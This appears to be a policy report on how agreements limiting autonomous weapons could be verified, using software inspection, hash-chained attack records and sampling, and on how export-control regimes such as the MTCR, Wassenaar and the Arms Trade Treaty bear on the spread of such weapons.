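An inspector can count the missiles under a drone's wings but cannot see whether the drone needs a human order to fire them, because that depends on its software. Few armed forces would let a foreign inspector read the software, and any that did could load a different version after the inspector left. In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) therefore considers it "virtually impossible" to confirm in advance that an uncrewed weapon cannot attack by itself.

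A state may not know whether its own weapons comply with an agreement. The Future Society, an AI policy organization, reports that states buying AI-enabled weapons often cannot test the functions that shape targeting and have to rely on the supplier's claims.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (the INF Treaty) banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that no comparable physical measurement exists for AI.

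Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, said verification should reveal any militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond and deny the violator its benefit (Mittelsteadt, *AI Verification*, 2021). By that standard, missing a few secretly autonomous drones would matter little, but missing the ability to convert thousands of drones to autonomous operation overnight would matter a great deal, because the other side would have almost no time to respond.

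### What other states can observe

The table sorts possible commitments roughly from the easiest to check to the hardest.

| Commitment | How another state could check it | How a violator could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep armed uncrewed craft out of a zone | Radar, patrols and passing ships | Send small or submerged craft, or blame a navigation fault |
| Limit the number or type of craft | Satellite pictures and visits to bases | Store craft in ordinary buildings, or arm civilian drones |
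| Give notice of exercises, deployments or accidents | Compare the notices with what radar and witnesses recorded | Leave out events that nobody else saw |
| Have a human approve each attack | Examine records afterwards | Stage the records or leave some out |
| Limit what the software can do | Read or test the software | Load another version after the inspection |

Pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons belong in the last two rows.

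A ban on all armed uncrewed craft would be much easier to verify than a ban on autonomous ones, since inspectors could look for guns, bomb bays and missile mounts. Altmann would prefer such a ban but thinks it is too late, because around 40 countries already own armed drones. He instead proposes requiring a responsible human to control every attack, with an exception for close-in defences such as the Phalanx gun.

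The US National Security Commission on AI, which advised Congress and the president until 2021, concluded that arms control for AI-enabled weapons was "currently technically unverifiable". *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues instead that states could prohibit some military uses of AI, though not all of them, if they agreed clearly on which ones to prohibit and found ways to check compliance, including intrusive inspections.

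### Inspecting part of the software

Mittelsteadt suggests that inspectors could check a drone without reading all of its software. A drone contains many subsystems, such as navigation, communications and fuel, and only some of them take part in firing. The owner would let inspectors examine the subsystem that releases weapons and keep the rest closed. Inspectors would assume that AI runs in every closed part, then trace where the weapons subsystem gets its orders. The drone would pass if orders to fire could come only from a source that inspectors can trace back to a human, and fail if they could come from a closed part.

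Most existing drones would be hard to divide in this way because their subsystems are too closely connected, so engineers would have to build the separation into new ones. The inspectors would also need access to the ground station, because a radio order to the drone looks the same whether an officer or a computer there sent it.

A cruder method is to open the drone and look for specialized AI chips. Mittelsteadt recommends it only as a first pass, because a small drone may be able to run its AI on an ordinary processor. A remotely piloted drone may also carry an AI chip for navigation, so finding one is only weak evidence that the drone is an autonomous weapon.

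Either way, the result holds only until the next software change. Inspectors could take a digital fingerprint of the approved software and check it against the drone's software at their next visit. But a state could load autonomous software for a war and restore the approved version afterwards. Legitimate updates would also change the fingerprint, so inspectors would have to check each one.

### Checking each attack afterwards

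In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) proposed checking what weapons had done rather than looking for a hidden ability to attack autonomously. Every attack by a remotely operated weapon would leave a sealed record of the human decision. Gubrud and Altmann wrote the paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who support a ban.

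1. An operator selects a target and orders the attack. The console saves what the operator saw and did, along with codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander.
2. A device at the console computes a short code, called a hash, from this record and stores it with the time. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because its design would be public. The record itself stays with the state.
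3. A second glass box, on the weapon, notes when the weapon fires and stores a hash of the weapon's own data.
4. The console sends its hash to the weapon by radio, and the weapon's glass box stores it. This shows that the two were in contact.
5. Inspectors from a treaty organization visit from time to time, collect the hashes and check that nobody has tampered with the boxes.
6. Later, the organization picks an attack and asks the state for the full record. It computes the hash again and compares it with the one it holds.

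The order at the console must come before the shot. If the weapon fired first, no human at that console caused it to fire.

In Altmann's 2024 article, the organization would wait until a record had lost its military value, probably not much longer than a year. It would choose which attacks to check at random or because something looked suspicious, such as a reaction too fast for a human or a swarm that split into more groups than the available operators could control. A loitering munition would transmit its data before it struck, and the console would compute both hashes.

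Altmann expects the equipment to cost very little compared with the weapons, since armed forces already record their remote attacks. A much larger drawback is that a state that followed the rule would have to give up attacks under jamming. Jamming could also begin just after a lawful shot and stop the hash from reaching the weapon, so a missing hash would be grounds for an inquiry but not proof of a violation.

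The rule behind the scheme is also stricter than anything states have accepted. Türkiye, explaining its position on the Geneva report in September 2026, said that references to human control should not be read as requiring constant direct control in every phase, according to the United Nations transcript. The same boxes could be used to check compliance with a looser rule. The console would seal the order that set a weapon's area, duration and permitted targets, and the weapon's box would seal where and when it fired. Inspectors would then compare the two. Altmann also suggests that states could begin voluntarily, with a trusted intermediary holding the hashes.

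### How a chain of hashes works

A hash function turns any amount of data into a code of fixed length. In Mittelsteadt's example, a common function called SHA-256 turns the nearly 40,000 words of the Book of Genesis into 64 characters. Changing a single letter produces a completely different code. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the code, or to find a second text with the same code.

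Gubrud and Altmann would hash each attack separately. Linking the hashes in a chain would also protect their order and make it harder to remove one. The console first computes a fingerprint *f* of each record. It then joins this to the previous chain code and hashes the result to get the next chain code *c*:

*f*ₙ = H(recordₙ)

*c*ₙ = H(*c*ₙ₋₁ + *f*ₙ)

H is the hash function, and the plus sign means joining two codes end to end. The first chain code has no predecessor, so *c*₁ is H(*f*₁). The codes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

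| Attack | Record, kept by the state | Fingerprint *f* | Chain code *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:14, operator A orders an attack on a radar | 91ab | 7c1e |
| 2 | 05:40, operator B orders an attack on a truck | e370 | b09f |
| 3 | 09:03, operator A orders an attack on a boat | 5d26 | 42d8 |

That evening the state sends the treaty organization only the last chain code, 42d8. The code commits the state to all three records without revealing any of them.

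Six months later, the organization asks about the truck. The state hands over record 2, the earlier chain code 7c1e and the later fingerprint 5d26. The inspectors hash record 2 and get e370. They join that to 7c1e, hash again and get b09f. They then join b09f to 5d26 and hash the result to get 42d8, which matches the code they have held for six months. They learn nothing about the radar or the boat except that the state recorded one attack before the one on the truck and another after it.

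If the state had changed 05:40 to 05:39 in the meantime, the fingerprint of record 2 and every chain code after it would be different. But if a record contained only a time and a name, an inspector could guess its contents by hashing possible entries until one matched. The console can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it.

### What the chain proves

A match proves that the record existed when the state deposited the code and that nobody has altered it since. The state also cannot remove, insert or reorder records in the chain without causing a mismatch.

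A deposited code does not prove that the original record was true. Software could have given the order while an officer posed at the controls for the camera, or one officer could have used another's key. An early deadline makes fabrication harder, because a state that has to deposit its codes within an hour has little time to invent a convincing video, whereas one that can wait for the next inspection may have months. But a unit whose communications are jammed may be unable to meet the one-hour deadline.

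A match also doesn't prove that the records are complete. A state can withhold the record of an attack before it enters the chain, and a drone without a glass box adds no entries. The best check comes from the other side, which usually knows when and where it was hit. Suppose it reports 60 drone strikes and the state can produce records of only 57. The other three may have been autonomous attacks, artillery fire that witnesses mistook for drones, or inventions by a government that wanted to embarrass its enemy. The chain can narrow the dispute to these three, but inspectors would need wreckage or recordings to settle it.

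### Illustration: inspecting a sample

Inspectors cannot examine everything, but a random sample can be quite powerful. Suppose a state declares 1,000 remotely piloted drones and has secretly put autonomous attack software on 20 of them. Inspectors choose 100 at random and always recognize the software when they examine a drone that has it. The chance that all 20 escape the sample is

(900/1000) × (899/999) × … × (881/981) ≈ 0.12.

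The inspectors therefore find at least one drone in violation about 88% of the time. They would need to inspect 138 drones to raise that to 95%. If only five drones were in violation, a sample of 100 would find at least one 41% of the time, but five drones are also less of a threat.

The software may be hard to recognize. If inspectors notice it in only half of the offending drones they examine, the 88% falls to about 64%.

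The calculation also depends on the state declaring all its drones and leaving their software unchanged. If the state keeps its 20 autonomous drones in an undeclared warehouse, inspectors could examine all 1,000 declared drones and find none of them. International nuclear inspections had this weakness, especially before the 1990s. They concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) notes, though those weapons programmes all ended or came to light before producing a bomb. If the state learns a day ahead which drones the inspectors will examine, it can also restore the permitted software overnight. Inspectors would therefore have to name the drones only on arrival, and nobody could be allowed to alter them until the inspection was over.

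Sampling works better on sealed records than on drones. Suppose a state made 10,000 attacks in a war, and 200 of the records lack a human order. A sample of 100 records would have about an 87% chance of including at least one of them, even though there are ten times as many records as there were drones. The state cannot fix the records overnight either, because the treaty organization already holds the codes. However, sampling cannot reveal attacks that were never recorded in the chain.

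### Why states refuse inspectors

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states often spend heavily on arms, even when agreed limits could leave both sides better off, because they fear what inspections would reveal. A state could remove the other side's fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation for the lack of agreements, by opening its bases, but the inspectors would also learn how to attack them. A deal therefore needs enough monitoring to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state gains an advantage worth breaking the deal for.

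They express the need for monitoring in a formal model. If one ignores the discount on future payoffs, a state keeps the deal when

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

*λ* is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. *S* is what the state loses if the deal collapses, *G* is what it gains from the new weapons, and *k* is what the effort costs. The left side is the expected loss from cheating and the right side is the expected gain. *λ* appears on the left because, in the model, a successful effort becomes known at once.

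With invented values of 0.3 for *λ*, 10 for *S*, 20 for *G* and 1 for *k*, the expected gain from cheating is 5. If the other side has a 10% chance of detecting cheating through spies and satellites, the expected loss is 3.7, so the state cheats. If inspections raise that chance to 30%, the expected loss rises to 5.1, just enough to deter the state from cheating.

Autonomous software makes the condition harder to meet. A state could upload it at almost no cost, it would probably work the first time, and the change could stay hidden until a battle. The condition then becomes roughly *τS* ≥ *G*. If inspectors would detect one conversion in five (*τ* = 0.2), the deal's value to the state (*S*) must be at least five times that of the secret advantage (*G*).

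Coe and Vaynman test their argument on several cases. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because spies and newspapers could watch shipyards. Limits on aircraft would have needed inspectors, since factories could switch from airliners to bombers. Britain refused them, partly to hide what one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself. The CIA had infiltrated inspection teams, and the office in charge of concealing the weapons also handled his personal security. Investigators after the 2003 war thought he wanted to keep Iran unsure whether he had such weapons, and he may well have had both motives.

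Negotiators can sometimes reduce the conflict between inspection and secrecy, as they did for the INF Treaty. The United States first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realized that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. It later proposed limiting access to one production plant, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

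The code that would show whether a drone complies often also contains military secrets. An inspector who learns how the software recognizes a tank may also learn how to disguise one from every drone that runs that version. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) studied 24 military technologies in *Dual Use Deception* and place drones since 2006 in a "dead zone" for arms control, because military drones are hard to tell from civilian ones and armed forces use them for so many tasks that inspections would expose much else about those forces. They suggest that states regulate behaviour instead of capabilities, but acknowledge that other states could then respond only after the damage was done.

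The Gubrud-Altmann scheme follows this approach. Delay makes it easier to accept, because a video of an attack is usually less sensitive after a year, though it would still show how good the cameras were and how the operators worked. The scheme stores a time with each hash, so anyone who stole these records would learn how often each console had been used to fire, although Gubrud and Altmann say a thief would get only "strings of gibberish". Depositing a single chain code a day for a whole force would hide most of the information about firing.

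*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how such worries can escalate. A state that fears what a rival could infer from its data shares less of it. The rival is then less certain that the state is complying and asks for more access, which makes the first state more fearful. AI speeds up this cycle because it can extract more from data that looks harmless. The paper is about monitoring AI training, but attack records could set off the same cycle.

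How much certainty states demand is also a political choice. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley notes that neither number came from technical experts. The treaty the two governments signed that summer did not cover underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors. Vaynman argues in a later book that politics can also help, because a new leader or domestic unrest sometimes makes rivals willing to accept a deal.

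### The Vienna Document and the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Vienna Document is a set of confidence-building measures among the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. The states exchange data on their forces and budgets every year, announce large exercises at least 42 days ahead and send officers to inspect one another. The document is politically but not legally binding.

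Miotto (2025), in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, recommends using the Vienna Document's methods for military AI, though he notes that the document does not cover it and that states are unlikely to update the document soon because of Russia's war against Ukraine. States would probably refuse to open their software but might share information about hardware, doctrine and spending. If a country sends AI-guided surveillance drones to a border, its neighbours may care more about why the drones are there than about how well the software works. Altmann proposes that states exchange photographs and measurements of their uncrewed weapons, as they already do for tanks.

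In February 2022 Ukraine used the Vienna Document to demand an explanation for the Russian troops on its border. Russia did not answer within the 48 hours allowed and invaded later that month. The refusal was a useful warning, but nothing in the document could stop an attack.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is legally binding and has its own inspectorate in The Hague, the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The organization has about 100 inspectors, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a research centre at Uppsala University. Inspectors visit declared military and industrial sites and can take samples. Any party can demand a challenge inspection at short notice, though none is known to have done so. By July 2023 the inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes in all. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes,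 but its declaration was incomplete, and the organization's investigators later held its air force responsible for several chemical attacks.

Chemical weapons leave more lasting evidence for inspectors than autonomous weapons would. A laboratory can identify traces of a nerve agent in soil weeks later, whereas an update can change an autonomous weapon's software before inspectors examine it. Chemical inspections also put a narrower range of secrets at risk. Vaynman and Volpe point out that chemical weapons had only a niche role in armed forces, so most of the pressure to limit inspections came from companies with trade secrets. Modern armies use drones in almost everything they do, so inspecting them could expose more military secrets.

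The two models therefore suit different jobs. States could use something like the Vienna Document to exchange numbers and types of weapons and notices of exercises, and could start within months. A permanent inspectorate would be better for keeping hashes and examining attack records, because a state at war would never hand these to officers from the other side. Altmann prefers an inspectorate for a worldwide treaty.

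A deal between two rivals would probably do without an independent inspectorate. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Who Watches?* found that 58 of 61 verification mechanisms in bilateral agreements (95%) relied on the parties to inspect each other, compared with 53% of those in multilateral agreements. Any new inspectorate would also go against a long trend. The Centre counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

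### Research on verifying AI agreements

Most research since 2025 has been about large AI models and the data centres that train and run them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes computing power as one of the most promising things to monitor, because developers of advanced AI cannot do without it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six largely independent methods:

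- security features built into AI chips;
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signals;
- programmes for whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence.

The study finds that states could probably evade the technical verification methods until much more research is done. It covers only AI that uses thousands of advanced chips running for months, and notes that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses.

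Autonomous weapons need far less computing power than satellites can detect. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If a drone's computer uses 20 watts, 500,000 drones would together use 10 megawatts, and they would not all be in one building. The paper also leaves out ordinary processors and consumer graphics chips, which can be enough for a small drone. An army can train vehicle-recognition software with a handful of chips, too few for a satellite to notice.

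Monitoring data centres could be more useful for decision-support systems, since the largest language models run on big clusters. But a government would have to let monitors into some of its most secret computing sites. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is cautiously optimistic about AI verification in general, but doubts that tools from industry will protect secrets as well as states demand in arms control.

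Checking computation by measuring electricity does not carry over well to autonomous weapons either. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) explains that a power meter cannot by itself confirm that a declared computation ran. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses detailed measurements of electrical current, but from a data-centre chip. On a drone, software that draws a box around a tank for the pilot does nearly the same work as software that attacks the tank. The decision to fire may add only a few instructions, too few to stand out in the current.

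The idea of sealing records and opening some later does carry over. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that hashes all data entering or leaving a data centre. The owner keeps the data, and the verifier later chooses which hashes to challenge, much as in the 2013 scheme. Physical monitoring is also needed to rule out hidden communication devices, a problem the paper does not try to solve. Weapons have the same problem, because a second radio could carry orders that bypass the glass box.

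Inspectors might also rerun a weapon's calculations. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) predicted the exact outputs of language models on several generations of Nvidia chips. The verifier has to know the hardware, software, model and how many requests the chip processed together. If this works on a weapon's computer, inspectors could feed a stored camera image to the declared software and check that it produces the recommendation in the log. A mismatch would suggest that the weapon had run something else. The owner would have to supply the software, perhaps on a jointly guarded computer that shows only whether the outputs match.

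The methods that depend on people need no special chips and would work for weapons of any size. Gubrud and Altmann expect powerful autonomous weapons to need extensive development and testing, which a state would struggle to hide. They would combine the attack records with routine inspections and national intelligence. A large programme involves many engineers, test crews and suppliers, any of whom might reveal it. But a state that already had a well-tested targeting aid might need only a few trusted programmers to let the aid fire on its own, and some governments would punish an informer's whole family.

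Altmann wrote in 2024 that the glass boxes still needed development and testing, and that researchers should systematically study ways of cheating. He cites a joint project in which Britain and Norway rehearsed nuclear disarmament inspections. Two allies could run a similar exercise using armed drones with glass boxes aboard. One would fly the drones and try to conceal a few autonomous attacks, and the other would try to detect them.

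## Limiting the spread of autonomous weapons

Inspections and sealed records work only with governments that accept them. Armed groups and criminals will not sign an agreement, and some governments will stay outside it. Non-proliferation measures are meant to keep autonomous weapons and their components from reaching these groups and governments. In August 2026, the UN secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urged states to set limits before autonomous weapons "proliferated beyond control". The ICRC repeated those words in its paper for the Geneva experts.

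Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons rely on plutonium and enriched uranium being rare and very hard to make. A small autonomous weapon contains nothing comparable. Most of its parts have civilian uses, and the several sets of rules that cover them leave large gaps.

### The parts of a Russian drone

In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency listed the parts it had found in the V2U, a small Russian attack drone used near the city of Sumy. The agency says the drone can search for and select targets by itself. That claim comes from one side in the war, and the drone's AI computer could be only for navigation, since the agency says the V2U also steers by comparing the ground below with stored pictures. But the parts list is useful either way, because a drone that chose its own targets would need much the same hardware.

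| Part | In the V2U | How easy it is to buy | Controls that might catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airframe and motor | Small winged body with a Chinese motor | Easy; hobby suppliers sell similar parts | Licences for complete military drones, rarely for hobby parts |
| Sensors | Camera and satellite positioning | Easy; good thermal cameras are harder to get | Licences for better thermal cameras, mostly not for those limited to nine frames a second |
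| Processor | Nvidia Jetson Orin, a module made for robots | Easy | Sanctions on Russia, but few general controls |
| Targeting software | Image recognition | Free for common vehicles; military versions are scarce | Licences for military software, not for published code |
| Communications | Modem for mobile-phone networks | Easy | Licences for military radios and some encryption |
| Warhead | Small explosive charge | Hard to buy legally | Arms export licences and national explosives laws |

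American rules on advanced AI chips do not cover the processor because they were written with data centres in mind. The rules of October 2023 score a chip by multiplying its trillions of operations per second by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works with. The most powerful Jetson Orin performs about 138 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a score of about 1,100, below the 1,600 at which restrictions start. Sanctions have banned sales of such electronics to Russia since 2022, so somebody probably bought the module legally in another country and shipped it to Russia.

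Autonomy also makes a drone's radio less important. Governments control good military radios fairly well, but a drone that finds its own target can operate without one.

Of an autonomous weapon's parts, the warhead is the one governments control best. Armed groups get round this by using grenades, salvaged shells or home-made explosives, but police in most countries already watch for people who buy detonators, while hardly anyone monitors camera sales.

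### The Missile Technology Control Regime

The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, set up the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987 to limit the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. The regime now has 35 members, including the United States, Russia, Türkiye and India, but not China, Iran or Israel. The members agree on a list of goods, and each decides on export licences under its own law. A member that wants to approve a sale that another has refused is expected to consult that member first.

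The strictest rules cover missiles and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Members are supposed to refuse nearly all such exports. Drones that can fly 300 kilometres with a smaller load fall into a second category, and members judge those exports case by case.

The Reaper exceeds both thresholds. The Iranian-designed Shahed-136, which Russia launches at Ukrainian cities, flies well over 1,000 kilometres but carries a warhead of roughly 50 kilograms, so it belongs in the second category. Most small attack drones reach neither threshold. A drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour would need five hours to cover 300 kilometres, and a battery-powered one can typically fly for an hour or less.

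Classifying weapons by range and payload made sense for missiles meant to carry nuclear warheads, but these measures have almost nothing to do with whether a weapon picks its own targets. A software update that makes a drone autonomous therefore does not change its category.

The regime has also become looser for large drones. In September 2025 the United States announced that it would treat them like crewed aircraft rather than missiles when reviewing exports. This makes it easier for the United States to sell Reapers to countries it had previously turned down.

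### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement covers far more of the items in the table. Its 42 members, which include Russia and Ukraine but not China, have kept two lists since 1996, one of weapons and one of civilian goods with military uses. The weapons list includes drones designed or modified for military use, whatever their range, and software specially designed for military equipment. Any member that followed the list would require a licence to export a complete V2U.

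Civilian drones are harder to classify. The second list covers drones that can fly out of their operator's sight if they can stay up for an hour. It also covers those that can stay up for between 30 minutes and an hour if they can also take off and fly stably in gusts of 46.3 kilometres an hour. The Chinese company DJI says its Mavic 3, a quadcopter that both armies in Ukraine have used widely, can fly for 46 minutes and in winds of up to 12 metres a second, or 43 kilometres an hour. The Mavic 3 therefore seems to fall outside the list, because its wind limit is about three kilometres an hour below the threshold.

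Software that anyone can download is exempt from export controls. The exemption protects researchers and ordinary programmers, but it also covers image-recognition models that can pick out trucks and people. CSIS proposed treating the software that commands a weapon as an autonomous weapon in its own right, but it was writing about the Pentagon's internal rules. If export officials adopted the same definition, a company that sold only the software would need an arms licence, but a free model on a public website would still be exempt.

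No member of the Wassenaar Arrangement can veto another member's sale, though members report some of their exports and refusals to one another. All members must agree to update the control lists, and Western governments blame Russia for blocking many updates since 2022. In September 2025 the European Union added items to its own list that Wassenaar's members had been unable to adopt, such as quantum computers and certain advanced chips, but these additions do little to control small drones.

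China, which makes most of the world's small drones and many of their parts, has its own export controls. Since 2023 it has required licences for some drone engines, thermal cameras and radio equipment, and since September 2024 it has banned exports of any civilian drone that the exporter knows is for military use. Both armies in Ukraine still use drones with Chinese parts. China could restrict the supply more than Wassenaar's members can, but it has little reason to do so on their terms.

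### The Arms Trade Treaty

Under the Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, a state party must refuse an arms export if it knows that the arms would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. In other cases, it must assess the risk that the buyer would use them to commit or facilitate serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law, consider ways to reduce that risk, and refuse the export if the remaining risk is "overriding".

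A serious assessment of an autonomous patrol boat sale would consider the buyer's coastline and training. A boat that works well in open water might be unacceptable in a strait full of fishing vessels. The exporter could reduce the risk by selling a version that cannot attack outside a fixed area, or by requiring the buyer's crews to train with it first.

The Arms Trade Treaty covers eight types of arms, from tanks to small arms, but does not mention autonomy. Parties must cover at least the weapons that the UN's register of arms transfers described when the treaty took effect. The register's description of missiles starts at a range of 25 kilometres, so a short-range loitering munition may fall outside this minimum, depending on whether a government classes it as a missile, an aircraft or ammunition. Parts count only if the export provides the ability to assemble a complete weapon, so a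 shipment of cameras and processors would not count.

The Arms Trade Treaty had 118 parties by August 2026, according to the ATT Secretariat's *Final Report* (2026) on that month's conference in Geneva. China is a party. Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, which attended the conference, have signed the treaty but not ratified it. The United States signed in 2013 but declared in 2019 that it would not join. Russia and Iran have not signed.

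The conference asked a working group to keep discussing the treaty's scope and national control lists, and to prepare possible elements of voluntary guidance on how arms companies should check for human rights and humanitarian risks. It also endorsed guidance from the ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation's *Chair's Report to CSP12* (2026) on weighing the risk of gender-based violence. Parties could add guidance on autonomous weapons in the same way, without amending the treaty.

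Even a careful assessment may not stop a sale to an ally. In September 2024 Britain concluded that there was a clear risk that Israel might use some British equipment in serious violations of humanitarian law, and suspended about 30 licences. It exempted F-35 fighter parts that went into a shared international pool, because stopping them would have disrupted the whole programme.

### The transfer clause in the Geneva text

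Under the December 2025 draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) in Geneva, states were to "refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law. They could still keep, acquire or transfer the minimum number needed for training and for developing countermeasures, provided they destroyed the weapons afterwards.

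Acheson records criticism of this exception as a loophole, and the chair's reply that it came from the Convention on Cluster Munitions. That treaty lets its parties keep a few cluster bombs to practise clearing them and to develop countermeasures. The parallel is weaker than it seems because the Geneva draft, unlike the treaty, did not specify what the training was for. A state that keeps a few autonomous weapons also keeps a working copy of their software, which it can install on thousands more.

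The transfer clause appears to have become paragraph 34 of the report adopted in September 2026. It was the fourth prohibition in the December version, and the prohibitions in the July draft ran from paragraph 31 to 34. Their order seems to have stayed the same, since the prohibition that the ICRC describes as paragraph 32 was second in December. Hours before the adoption, according to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that the paragraphs using the word "must", including paragraph 34, only reflected existing obligations, and that each state was bound only as far as its own obligations went. It added that nothing in the report should affect legitimate research, development and industrial activity. Türkiye's reading of the clause has some importance because it sells armed drones to dozens of countries.

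The clause forbids very little on any reading. Almost every autonomous weapon has some lawful use, such as attacking warships far from shipping lanes, and an exporter can point to that use whoever the buyer is. A rule against transferring weapons that target people would cover many more. The ICRC has proposed banning such weapons, partly on the grounds that armed groups, criminals and police forces could acquire or modify them. It bases this warning on experience with other weapons, not on known cases.

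It is also unclear how far the clause reaches into the supply chain. The adopted definition describes "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together", whereas earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) argues that this change could extend the definition to separate sensors and analysis software that only feed data to a weapon, although the chair said the meaning had not changed. Under that reading, an exporter of battlefield software might be transferring part of an autonomous weapon. The exporter's lawyers would reply that the software on its own can be used lawfully.

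So far, the text is not binding. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the November review conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty and that the talks will continue until 2028.

### What armed groups use now

Armed groups have used drones as weapons for about a decade. In October 2016 a booby-trapped Islamic State drone killed two Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq, and within months the group was dropping grenades from quadcopters over Mosul. Mexican cartels and jihadists in the Sahel now do the same. In July 2024 a drone launched by the Houthis in Yemen killed a man in Tel Aviv. In August 2025 an armed group in Colombia used a drone against a police helicopter, and at least 12 officers died.

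Nearly all of these weapons seem to have had little autonomy. A person steers the quadcopters by video. The long-range drones mostly fly to coordinates entered before launch by a person, who therefore chose the target, so these drones are not autonomous weapons in the sense used here. There seems to be no well-documented case of an armed group using a weapon that selected its own target.

The case people cite most often involved a government. In March 2021, UN investigators reported that forces allied with Libya's recognized government had pursued retreating fighters in 2020 with weapons that included the Turkish-made Kargu-2, a small loitering munition. The investigators wrote that the weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, but they did not show that a Kargu-2 had chosen a target or killed anyone. The manufacturer says that an operator has to select the target. Libya was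 under a UN arms embargo at the time.

Armed groups may not need autonomy yet. A drone flown by a pilot over a video link is cheap and works well against an enemy without jammers. As armies and police buy jammers, these groups will have more reason to want software that can finish an attack without a pilot. However, a drone that trails a fibre-optic cable also defeats jamming and needs no AI.

### Checking customers

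The Islamic State bought much of its drone equipment from ordinary shops. In 2018, Don Rassler, a researcher at the US military academy's Combating Terrorism Center, traced the group's purchases to more than a dozen companies in at least seven countries. Manufacturers and dealers could look for warning signs, such as a new company that orders 300 motors, pays through a third country and cannot say what it makes.

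The European Union requires sellers of chemicals that can be made into explosives to report suspicious purchases to the authorities within 24 hours. A similar rule for drone parts would need a quantity threshold, because hobbyists buy the same motors one set at a time.

When sellers screen buyers separately, a front company refused by one can try another. Suppose, hypothetically, that each seller spots and refuses such a company 80% of the time. If the company tries ten sellers and their checks are independent, the chance that all ten refuse is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so it has an 89% chance of finding a supplier. Even if each seller caught it 95% of the time, it would still have a 40% chance. The sellers would do much better if the other nine learned of the first refusal, which in practice means that a government or trade body has to keep a list of refused buyers.

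### Making civilian drones harder to arm

In a 2019 roadmap, Arkin, Russell, Scharre and others suggested geofencing, which stops a drone from flying in forbidden areas, along with a hard-wired kill switch and control software built into chips that nobody can reprogram. A manufacturer could also program a drone to land if its weight suddenly drops in flight, as it would after releasing a grenade. But drones that deliver medicine or spray crops also lose weight, so the rule would suit camera drones better.

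Such features mainly stop people without technical skills. Soldiers in Ukraine have replaced or altered the software on DJI drones to remove the maker's restrictions. Anyone who builds a drone from parts can install ArduPilot, a free, open-source autopilot program. Companies may also stop imposing restrictions. In January 2025 DJI stopped blocking flights over most restricted areas in the United States and began showing pilots a warning they can dismiss, arguing that responsibility belongs with the pilot.

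### Guarding stockpiles

The more capable weapons may be easier to steal from an army than to build in a workshop. After Libya's government fell in 2011, looters emptied its depots, which had held thousands of shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles. Since 2003, the United States has helped other countries destroy about 40,000 such missiles that they did not need or could not guard. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement also agreed that buyers should store the missiles and their launch mechanisms in separate places, so that a thief would have to break into both.

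An army could similarly store the targeting software for autonomous weapons, or the code that unlocks it, away from the airframes. An exporter could go further and make the code expire unless the buyer renews it every few months. Stolen weapons would then stop working, but so would purchased ones if the two governments fell out, and many buyers would refuse those terms.

### Limiting access to trained targeting models

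The trained model is the part of an autonomous weapon that spreads most easily. YOLOv8s, a free model that finds objects in pictures, has about 11 million parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 22 megabytes, which an ordinary mobile connection of ten megabits a second can send in 18 seconds.

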